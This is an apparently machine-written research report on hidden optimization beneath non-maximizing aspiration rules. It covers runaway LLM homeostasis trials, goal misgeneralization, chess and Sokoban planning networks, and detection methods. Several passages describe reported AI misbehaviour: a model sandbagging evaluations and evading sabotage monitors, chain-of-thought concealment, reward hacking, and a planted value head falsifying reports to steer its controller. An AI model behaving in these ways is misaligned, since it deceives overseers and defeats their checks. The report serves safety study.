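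| In training, through a reward that peaks at the target | Results on the training tasks | The procedure the network learns, and its results elsewhere |

The prompt is the easiest place to put an aspiration, but it is also where the aspiration binds the model least. If the household writes "bring home 23 apples on average", the model will probably plan for about 23, but no code calculates a feasibility interval or checks the result. No code updates the target as the robot buys apples either, so the model has to work out correctly at each step how many are left to buy.

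### Eight plans from the same search

Suppose instead that a program asks the model for eight plans, estimates how many apples each would bring, and applies the aspiration rule to the estimates. In every chain of thought, the model has already compared about 1,000 ways to run the errand and kept the one least likely to fail. On average, the eight plans would bring 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 28 and 31 apples. The program tosses a coin to choose between the plans for 22 and 24, so the expected Total is 23.

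The surest way to get apples is to reserve some at every stall in town and cancel the surplus at closing time, so all eight plans do that. The stallholders turn other customers away and are left with unsold fruit. The program controls how many apples the robot brings home, but it can't avoid the reservations because all of the model's plans include them.

One can measure both stages of selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Keeping the best of 1,000 options takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Choosing one plan out of eight takes three. The program therefore adds at most three bits to the ten that went into each plan, and removes none of those ten.

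If the model writes a particular plan with probability *P*, the chance that the plan appears at least once in eight samples is at most 8*P*. So no way of choosing among the samples can make the plan more than eight times as likely, which gives the limit of three bits. The same holds for kinds of plan. This is reassuring if dangerous plans are rare, because a kind that makes up one plan in a million can make up at most eight in a million after the choice.

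But it also limits how much good the program can do, which depends more on what the model usually writes than on how the program chooses. If only one plan in a hundred comes from ordinary shopping habits and the rest come from a search, eight samples will include an ordinary plan less than 8 per cent of the time. If half of all plans were ordinary, 255 batches out of 256 would include at least one, and the program could use a safety criterion to look for it.

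The result is worse if the model searches for the largest number of apples. Each of the eight plans might then yield about 400 apples on average. To average 23, the program would have to carry out one of these plans with probability 23/400, or on about one errand in 17, and otherwise stay at home. This is again the crude rule of maximizing some of the time and otherwise doing nothing, with the language model doing the maximizing.

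Drawing 1,000 plans would make an ordinary one easier to find, but it would also allow ten bits of selection. A program that used them to get as close as possible to 23 would favour plans with elaborate error correction. A quantilizer, which samples at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, depends just as much on that distribution.

The three-bit limit applies to a single choice. A program that picks one of eight possible next steps a hundred times during an errand can apply up to 300 bits, which gives it far more influence over the result. If the program instead picks a plan once and leaves the model to carry it out, the model determines whatever the plan left open.

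### Rewarding the model for hitting the target

A designer who wants to train the aspiration into the model needs a reward that is highest at the target. An obvious choice is −(*x* − 23)², where *x* is the number of apples the robot brings home. Over many errands,

average reward = −(average of *x* − 23)² − variance of *x*.

An aspiration for the expected Total concerns only the first term. Suppose one plan averages 23 apples with a standard deviation of 3, and another averages 22 with a standard deviation of 1. The first meets the aspiration exactly but scores −9, while the second misses it and scores −2, so training favours the second. Training would most favour a plan that secured exactly 23 apples every time, whatever that involved. The household does want small swings, but this reward keeps increasing as the swings shrink far below the size that matters to the household.

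Giving full marks for anything from 21 to 25 apples removes the reward for precision within that range. The model can still earn more by raising its chance of landing there from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which is the old worry that an agent with a fixed paperclip target will keep working to be more certain of meeting it. In both versions the reward depends on the number of apples, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned a sensible shopping habit from one that searches for highly reliable plans, or from one that pursues something else that happened to require about 23 apples on every training errand.

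### A target among the inputs

The Decision Transformer (2021) takes the requested return as an input, so its training doesn't reward it for hitting one fixed target.

Dima and colleagues describe the Decision Transformer's goal as making the expected return equal a particular value. Its training doesn't quite match this goal, because the network learns from records of individual outcomes, while an aspiration concerns their average. Suppose that on half of the recorded errands the robot walked and bought one pack of three apples. On the other half it took the bus, which arrives in time on two trips out of three, and bought two packs whenever it got there in time. Every record that ends with six apples is then a bus trip. If asked for six apples, a network that had learned these records perfectly would take the bus every time and average four. Algorithm 1 would walk and buy two packs, which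 guarantees six. No record matches a request for 2.5 apples, so the response would depend on how the network generalizes.

The lack of a separate outer rule may matter more for hidden optimization than any mismatch between requested and actual returns. When an agent that runs Algorithm 1 overshoots, an engineer can read the aspiration, the two candidates and the mixing probability at each step, and tell whether the rule or the values are at fault. In a Decision Transformer, the target is one input to a network that also does everything else. Tanaka and colleagues had to measure the network's attention to discover that the target hardly affected its actions. If such a network had learned to search for good plans, no boundary in the code would separate the search from the target.

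### Language models told to keep a level

A language model with a number in its prompt resembles a Decision Transformer that has had no training on returns. In *BioBlue*, two independent researchers, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), ran the most direct test of whether such a model keeps to a bounded target. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, on four text-only tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model.

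The central task is homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a healthy level. At each step the model picks a non-negative amount to add, and the environment adds a random change. The model earns 1 point per unit it adds. Once the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of difference. One version has a single level, and another has two independent levels, each with a target of 100. The prompt explains the objectives and lists all past observations, actions and rewards.

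Both models mostly succeeded with one level, but with two they often kept both in range for a while and then pushed one far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second level after it was already too high, and finished about 230 units above the target. In another trial, the additions grew until the model was adding 325 units at a time by step 99, when the level stood almost 11,000 units above a target of 100.

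The balancing task sets no upper bound on either of two totals, but it rewards keeping them even. At each step, the model divides up to ten units between them. Added units earn less as a total grows, and the model loses points when the totals drift apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits but gave more and more to the first total. By step 11 it was giving that total all ten units, and it continued until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. Adding a hint about balance to the prompt improved performance, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still went from an even split to giving everything to one total within six steps.

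In the fourth task, the models harvested a renewable resource. GPT-4o mini took too little, repeating a cycle of two, three and four units, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat too much, which slowed the regrowth.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to catalogue kinds of failure rather than rank models, so they published their logs but no failure rates, which makes it hard to say how common the runaway trials were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a companion post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some trials went well to the end, but that a model that "flips" usually doesn't recover.

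### Was it maximizing?

Something simpler than maximization seems to explain the runaway trials, although they look like maximization. At step 99 of the accelerating trial, the model earned 325 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000 to the penalty for the excess. An agent that maximized its reported rewards would have stopped adding units long before. Claude 3.5 Haiku also earned less than it could have in the balancing trial. By the published formula, its lopsided totals earned about 254 points for harvesting over the whole episode, while an even split would have earned about 337. The imbalance penalty took away another 460 points in the last step alone.

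The sequences are also regular. In the accelerating trial, the additions were 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 near the start of the acceleration and 310, 315, 320 and 325 near the end of the trial. In the trial with the hint, the splits were 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10. A model that continued the pattern in its own recent replies would produce sequences like these even if it had no objective.

That is one of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's explanations, which they call self-imitation drift. They offer three others. The model may fall back on an assumption that more is better, its training may have taught it to add up objectives as if one could fully replace another, or long repetition may push its internal state towards erratic behaviour. The training explanation fits the balancing task better than the homeostasis task, where even simply adding the rewards favours stopping, because each extra unit above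 the permitted band gains 1 point and loses 10. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours self-imitation, but leaves open why the failures appear only when there are several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present the results as evidence about behaviour, not about the mechanism behind it.

These trials therefore aren't good evidence of inner optimization. By the procedural definition, a maximizer has to search for the action with the highest value, and a model can produce numbers that climb by five without searching. One could test this by hiding the history and showing the model only the current levels, which are all the task requires. That should stop self-imitation but not a learned preference for more.

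The two runaway trials are better evidence against relying on the prompt. A single line of code that adds whatever is missing, and adds nothing when the level is above target, could not have produced either one. A program that chose among eight sampled replies would have helped less, because late in the accelerating trial most of the eight might have been large additions.

### What newer models do

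Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the models of 2026, so the closest evidence comes from studies of other goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) placed agents in a simulated stock market with instructions to maximize a hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Because the goal was to maximize profits, the study doesn't show how well the models would keep to a moderate target. It does support the idea that the actions in an agent's history can outweigh its instructions, even in stronger models.

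The task in a second study, *SimulCost* (2026), is closer to a request for "enough". Language models choose settings for physics simulations, and the instructions say that every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs identified five recurring failures. In one, a model finds an acceptable solution early but keeps looking for the "optimal solution". In another, it picks settings much finer than the task requires. Models also failed in the opposite way, by stopping at the first acceptable result and missing a lower-cost one, so the study doesn't show a uniform tendency to maximize.

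Agents can also fail because a task is long. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents in simulated economies where, for example, the goal of cutting labour costs may conflict with a minimum wage. Every model broke some rules, and a model that followed them at first could still break them later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but each failed in some. These failures had no clear link to how full the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) had become. The BioBlue failures also appeared long before the window was full.

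The survey also lists context compaction, the compression of earlier text to save space, among the causes of goal drift. An aspiration in the prompt is particularly at risk because the target exists only in that text. A program that applies the rule from outside can store its target as a number in its own memory, so it doesn't depend on the model to preserve it.

### Does the reasoning show the search?

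A household that can't constrain the agent's reasoning might still be able to read it. If the chain of thought lists 1,000 ways to secure apples and keeps the surest one, the reader can see the search. In *SimulCost*, experts identified needless searches for an optimum partly by reading the models' reasoning. BioBlue provides no such evidence because its models had to reply with only numbers and wrote no reasoning.

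How much a reader can learn from a chain of thought depends on whether it is faithful and whether it is monitorable. It is faithful if its steps are the ones that led to the answer, and monitorable if a reader can tell from it whether the model is doing something that matters, such as breaking a rule. An unfaithful chain of thought may still be monitorable if it leaves out many steps but includes the one the reader needs. A search may leave no trace in the text, since researchers have found signs of planning in the internal activity of some networks.

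The evidence on monitorability has become less favourable in about a year. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI later introduced a test called CoT-Control and found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. The company took this as support for monitoring, because a model that can't control the text can't easily keep things out of it.

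GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakens that argument. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports control scores of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. Another news site, The Stack, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that Astra's monitorability is "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths.

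When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. Most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to. OpenAI reports no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If that is right, a long comparison of 1,000 shopping plans would be harder to conceal than a short decision to prefer one shop.

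OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought was harder to monitor would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

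Forkast also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that makes its internal traces harder to read. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If the report is correct, more of a search could happen inside the network before any text appears.

For an aspiration agent, the chain of thought is more useful for finding a search than for ruling one out. A program could use it to choose among the eight plans by preferring the one whose reasoning looks most like ordinary shopping. If one chain of thought in 1,000 conceals its search, the program would pick such a plan at most eight times in 1,000. That limit would no longer hold if engineers trained the model on the same preference, because training could make concealment the norm.

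## Do trained networks contain optimizers of the kind the worry needs?

Some trained networks plan internally, and at least one small network compares competing plans and suppresses the weaker one. But none of the studies below found a component that used its outputs to steer another part of a system towards a goal of its own. A value head would have to do this to get around an aspiration rule. The evidence is strongest for search and weaker for the other claims in this table.

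| Claim about a network | What an experiment has to show |
|---|---|
| It searches | It forms several possible plans, evaluates them and acts on the best |
| It has an objective | An internal criterion ranks the plans, and changing the criterion changes the choice |
| Its objective departs from training | The criterion favours something that training did not reward |
| It influences another part of the system | It selects its outputs for what the other part will do with them |

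### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the tree search to find out whether the network looks ahead by itself. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, then removed those that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, because the latter might not require look-ahead. About 22,500 remained.

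The network keeps separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece removed. Then they copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original. If the network looks ahead, this should disrupt it most when the square is the one the player will move to after the opponent's reply.

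Interfering with that square in the tenth of the network's 15 layers lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest reduction among 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would cut 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Two further tests support this. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, predicted the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The researchers also found a single connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

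Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in positions picked because they seem to need it. This isn't yet evidence of search, because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela had no clear favorite between two roughly equal moves. Interfering with the later squares of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves.

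### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a small network called DRC that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning algorithm, yet it solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before its first move.

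In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's intended route. To test whether the network uses this map, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added numbers to the activations to mark the long route as the plan.

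| Route the researchers changed | Agent took the long route | After random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90 to 99 per cent | 28 to 34 per cent |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81 per cent | 4 to 32 per cent |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Results for random changes varied widely between attempts, but the difference is still large. Bush and colleagues also watched the map develop, and it seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Based on examples, they describe this as resembling a search.

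Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, were more cautious about that word. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found clear evidence of a plan. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. On difficult standard levels, changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action to match 49 per cent of the time.

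The agent also walked in circles early in a level, before it had touched a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made it wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the circles disappeared. Training had apparently taught the network to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

But the team could not find a value attached to each plan, and the time the network needed was unrelated to how much work a standard search algorithm would have to do. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search.

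A year later, an overlapping team, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), examined the network's weights directly and came to a different view in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that parts of the network work like transparent sheets laid over the board, with one or more for each direction. A high number on a square of a "down" sheet means that the agent will push a box on that square down.

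1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Its weights extend these marks a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which lets another route take its place.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers checked the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one route soon remained active, but when they cut the connections between the competing directions, both did. Erasing what the sheets had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the rest of the network.

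This network forms alternatives, drops those that fail and picks one of the remainder, so I would call it a crude search. Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that it settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. That depends on whether the network also has an objective, for which the evidence is weaker. They argue that the numbers on the sheets act much like a value function, since targets send out positive numbers and obstacles negative ones. But none of these studies changed the network's goal and showed that its plans changed to match. The 2024 study came closest. It tried to change which target the agent would head for next, but the agent's action changed as intended in only about 5 per cent of cases. The probe may have been applied in the wrong place, but so far researchers can control this network's routes much better than its goals.

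DRC also has a value head, which, according to the 2025 study, probably works by counting the active squares on the sheets. If so, this trained head gets its estimate from an internal planner, which would be a harmless use of search.

### Rhymes in language models

The best-known evidence from language models is a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model wrote something else.

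Later studies distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, the network represents the final word early. In backward planning, that word then shapes the words leading up to it, as when a writer puts "an" instead of "a" because "elephant" is coming. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on rhymes and short questions, and could alter both kinds of planning by changing the activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less planning in the Qwen-3 family. Changing the rhyme features in the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the rhyme, but the paper found no strong backward planning.

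The disagreement may come partly from how the studies measure planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the upcoming rhyme from places where swapping the activations changes that rhyme. Only a change in the rhyme shows that the network uses the information.

Even the most favourable of these results shows only that a model chose a word in advance. None shows a model drafting several lines and ranking them, and choosing a rhyme for the end of one line is much simpler than planning to influence a shopping robot. The models are also small by 2026 standards, so the results provide little evidence about what the largest ones do internally.

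### One search or many habits?

Sceptics think that networks mostly learn many local rules of thumb, each useful in its own circumstances, and that calling these rules "search" overstates what they do. There is decent evidence for this. Nikankin and colleagues, cited in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. In Leela, Cruz found that one part of the network matters most in positions that end in checkmate and another in positions that don't. A single general search would have no obvious need for that division. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

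DRC's planning also has limits. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on simple zigzag corridors. It solved every one up to 15 by 15 squares but none from 16 by 16 upwards, however much computing time it had, whereas a textbook search algorithm would have solved the larger ones given more time.

The reply is that the rules of thumb are more general than the sceptical picture suggests. The part of Leela that matters in checkmates responds to a certain pattern of moves whether it begins now, two moves later or four moves later. DRC was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers replaced its output stage with one that accepts any size, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. That is a modest score, but a network that had memorized small boards should have solved almost none.

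DRC also suggests that the two sides are partly describing the same thing. Each of its weights applies a local rule, such as "extend this route by one square" or "suppress the weaker neighbour". No single rule plans anything, but together they find a route around a wall, so a network can consist of local rules and still search. The sceptics are right that such a network may have no single place where an objective is written down. This makes a hidden objective harder to find and also gives less reason to assume that one exists.

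Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", in which Leela would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but finally chose another. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described still worked in these puzzles. A probe could predict the player's following move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved.

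The network failed because its late layers are biased towards safe moves. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of them. The adjustment also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, but its success rate across a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. So even confirming that a component contains a search doesn't tell us what the component will output, because a bias in later layers can override the search's result.

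### Objectives that depart from training

DRC's internal values depart slightly from its training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so values that matched it would be lower for longer routes, but the numbers on the sheets ignore length. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because that route connects to the target first and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the departure benign, and it is, but it shows that a network can score well in training with a criterion slightly different from the one its designers set.

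The larger departures come from experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the classic case, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two more of their tests. Agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys later collected every key they could find, even when half the keys were useless.

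These experiments show only what the agents did, and an agent can run to the right without representing any goal. *Institutional AI* therefore overstates the result when it calls this work "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) goes further by scoring failed agents on the suspected wrong goal, which was not used in training. The agents did well on it, so they hadn't simply become incompetent, but the score still measures only behaviour.

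Researchers have since found similar failures in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to pick the position instead of the answer, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of question not included in the training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places emergent misalignment, a more worrying result, in the same family. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects, which is a much broader change than running to the wrong end of a level. Neither result shows that the model searches for ways to achieve a goal.

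### Does the failure need search?

Goal misgeneralization doesn't need search, since a habit that generalizes badly is enough. Suppose the apple stall has a red awning, and the robot's value head has learned to assign apples to red awnings. One week a pear seller takes over the stall. The head still values walking at 3 to 6 apples, so a robot that aims for 2.5 and pairs walking with staying at home walks on 5/6 of its errands. It comes home with no apples even though the aspiration rule works as intended, because the value the rule relies on is no longer correct.

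Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own training procedure on its forgotten puzzles and found that the procedure would have placed 93.1 per cent of the weight on the winning move. So the training objective was sound, and the look-ahead had found the answer. The network failed because it applied a preference for safety, which makes sense in most games, to positions where it was wrong.

For anyone building an aspiration agent, most of the demonstrated danger therefore comes from ordinary bad generalization. Search would matter because, unlike a fixed habit, it could adjust the false values to each new request, making them harder to correct. Such a head would have to meet four conditions. Studies so far support only the first, that trained networks can search, and their evidence comes from games.

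### Influence through reports

Leela does offer one well-measured case of a trained component influencing an outer algorithm. In the full engine, the network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The tree search spends more time on moves that the policy head rates highly, then plays the move it has examined most, so a poor suggestion wastes search time. On the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine needed more search to find the winning move with the network's final suggestions than with those from one layer earlier. On puzzles that the network could already solve, the final layer helped.

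The policy head assigns higher probability to safe moves, which makes the search worse. Nothing suggests that it does this *in order to* distract the search. It influences the search without pursuing an objective, like the undertrained head that produced false values in Dumas's experiments.

The case is also mildly reassuring, because the outer search usually recovers. It plays out the suggested moves and evaluates the resulting positions with the value head, which rated the position after the winning move above the one after the network's own choice in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planners with a similar safeguard, in which one part proposes targets and an estimator can reject the bad ones, but Algorithm 1 has no such check.

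### The experiment that is missing

Researchers have found search or planning in some trained networks, but none of those networks operated beneath a non-maximizing action-selection rule. Dumas put trained value heads beneath such a rule but measured only the returns. No study discussed here looks for search inside a network beneath such a rule, so the central worry of this report remains untested.

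A first experiment could be small, since DRC has only 1.29 million parameters and Taufeeque and colleagues have published their models and code. One could train a version of it on levels with two boxes to estimate, for each action, the lowest and highest number of boxes the agent could still get onto targets. Algorithm 1 would then choose the actions. A room of 8 by 8 squares allows at most 2,016 arrangements of two boxes and 62 positions for the agent, or about 125,000 states. Including the step count in the state, so that the agent never returns to the same state, raises the total to about 6 million with a limit of 50 steps. An ordinary computer could calculate every true feasibility interval and compare it with the head's estimate.

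The experiment needs two heads. The first is trained only for accuracy. The second is trained for accuracy and also rewarded whenever the agent goes to the left side of the room, and it has access to the number of boxes the user has requested. The second head is planted to check that the test can detect steering.

Suppose the agent can go left or right, and either choice leaves anything from 0 to 2 boxes within reach. With accurate values, Algorithm 1 chooses between them with equal probability. If the user asks for one box, the head can make the rule always go left by giving a false value for going right, namely exactly 2 boxes, so that only going left matches the request. If the user asks for two boxes, the same false value doesn't work, because both actions match. The value for going right would instead have to be at most 1.

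| What the head reports about going right | Goes left when asked for one box | Goes left when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, 0 to 2 | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always exactly 2 | Every time | Half the time |
| Exactly 2 when asked for one box, 0 to 1 when asked for two | Every time | Every time |

The average number of boxes is correct in every cell, so the researchers would learn nothing from the returns alone. The middle row shows the pattern a bad habit would produce, and the bottom row shows the pattern expected if a head chose its reports for their effect. A head could also memorize the bottom row, so the researchers would have to hold back some room layouts and requests, such as an average of 1.5 boxes, and test whether the steering carried over to them. They could then erase any routes to the left side from the network's sheets. If the reports became accurate, an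 internal plan had been producing the false ones.

Success with the planted head would show only that a small network can learn to steer the rule when training rewards it for doing so. The result for the head trained on accuracy alone would matter more. If its errors stayed the same when the request changed, that would favour the view that ordinary training produces bad habits rather than schemers, at least in networks of this size. Repeating the experiment with a planted head beneath a maximizing rule would show whether an aspiration makes steering harder to learn.

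## How could hidden optimization be detected or limited?

A household could detect some hidden optimization from its shopping records, but not the kind that leaves the results normal. Detecting that kind requires examining the component itself, and the methods are still immature. Limits that hold regardless of what a component outputs are more dependable, but the best of them needs a trusted sample of ordinary behaviour.

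### What shopping records can show

An honest robot that aims for 2.5 apples by either walking to the market or staying at home brings back three apples on 5/6 of its errands and none on the rest. If a component makes it walk every time, it always brings back three. The probability that an honest robot brings back three apples on 17 errands in a row is (5/6)¹⁷, or 4.5 per cent. After 17 such errands, about four months of weekly shopping, the household could reject, at the usual 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that the robot is honest.

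The household has to choose the 17 errands in advance, because an honest robot walks on 17 in a row after about 127 errands on average, and a household that waited for such a run would eventually accuse it wrongly. Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. If the robot walked on 90 per cent of its errands instead of 83, the household would need about 170 errands, or more than three years, for an 80 per cent chance of noticing.

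A component that maximizes market visits while keeping the average at 2.5 makes the robot walk on 5/6 of its errands and buy one pack each time, exactly as the honest robot does. Any given record has the same probability under both explanations, so even a million errands would provide no evidence for one over the other.

A fuller record would help only if the household knew what it should contain. With correct values, a robot that prefers candidates close to its aspiration always takes the bus, so a log without bus tickets would look suspicious. But to know that, the household would have to work out the true values itself, which is impractical for most real tasks, though easy for this errand.

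The household could also experiment. Suppose a neighbour starts selling packs of three apples, and an honest robot would toss a coin between the neighbour and the market. It would have only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the market on five trips in a row, so a robot that did so would look biased. This works because the household happened to test for market visits, and the same experiment would not detect a component whose objective was bus rides.

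A real agent has shown this kind of bias. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. One maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. In another maze with a useless key, 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make the bias a habit rather than the result of a search. They could detect it because they had placed the key themselves and compared the results with those from a maze without one.

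Good behaviour in familiar conditions also doesn't establish what an agent will do in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this even for an agent that is known to maximize a given quantity and that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects depend partly on blood pressure. Two different internal models fit all the observations equally well. If a second drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level, the first treatment is better according to one model and the second is better according to the other. Observers can sometimes rule out a decision, mainly when the new conditions were already common in the data. They would have less information about a hidden component, because they wouldn't know its objective either.

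### Checking the values

Some steering that leaves results normal can be detected in the numbers passed to the rule, such as the false value that keeps the robot off the bus. The head gives taking the bus a minimum value of 3.5 apples, but it also correctly gives three as the fewest apples a robot at the market can buy. A robot that takes the bus and buys as little as possible therefore can't average more than three, even if the bus is always on time. A program could find this contradiction by comparing each action's value with the values of the states that follow it.

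The comparison is easy to run in a small world, but it relies on the world model. A false probability of catching the bus could make a false value look consistent, so the check works best if the head and the world model are trained separately. The household could also occasionally order a bus trip to test the value directly. This wastes some errands, and in a large world it can cover only a small share of the possible actions.

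If every value were correct, neither check would detect a component that steered the robot by proposing certain candidates. Someone would have to inspect the procedure that picks the candidates. If that procedure is itself a trained network, its outputs may look reasonable, and the evidence would have to come from inside the network.

### Can goal-directedness be measured?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It tests how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function *U*. To allow for imperfect agents, the measure uses a family of model policies. In a single decision, a model policy takes action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected *U* after *a*). If β is 0 the policy acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer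 to always taking the best action. The score is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log π_β(*a*) − log(1/*n*),

where π_β is the model policy, *n* is the number of available actions, and the average is over the actions the system really takes. For several decisions, one adds up the terms. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69. If it does so only 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19.

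The measure has some sensible properties. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal agent's score for reaching its goal fell as they enlarged the goal region, which made success easier and therefore weaker evidence of trying.

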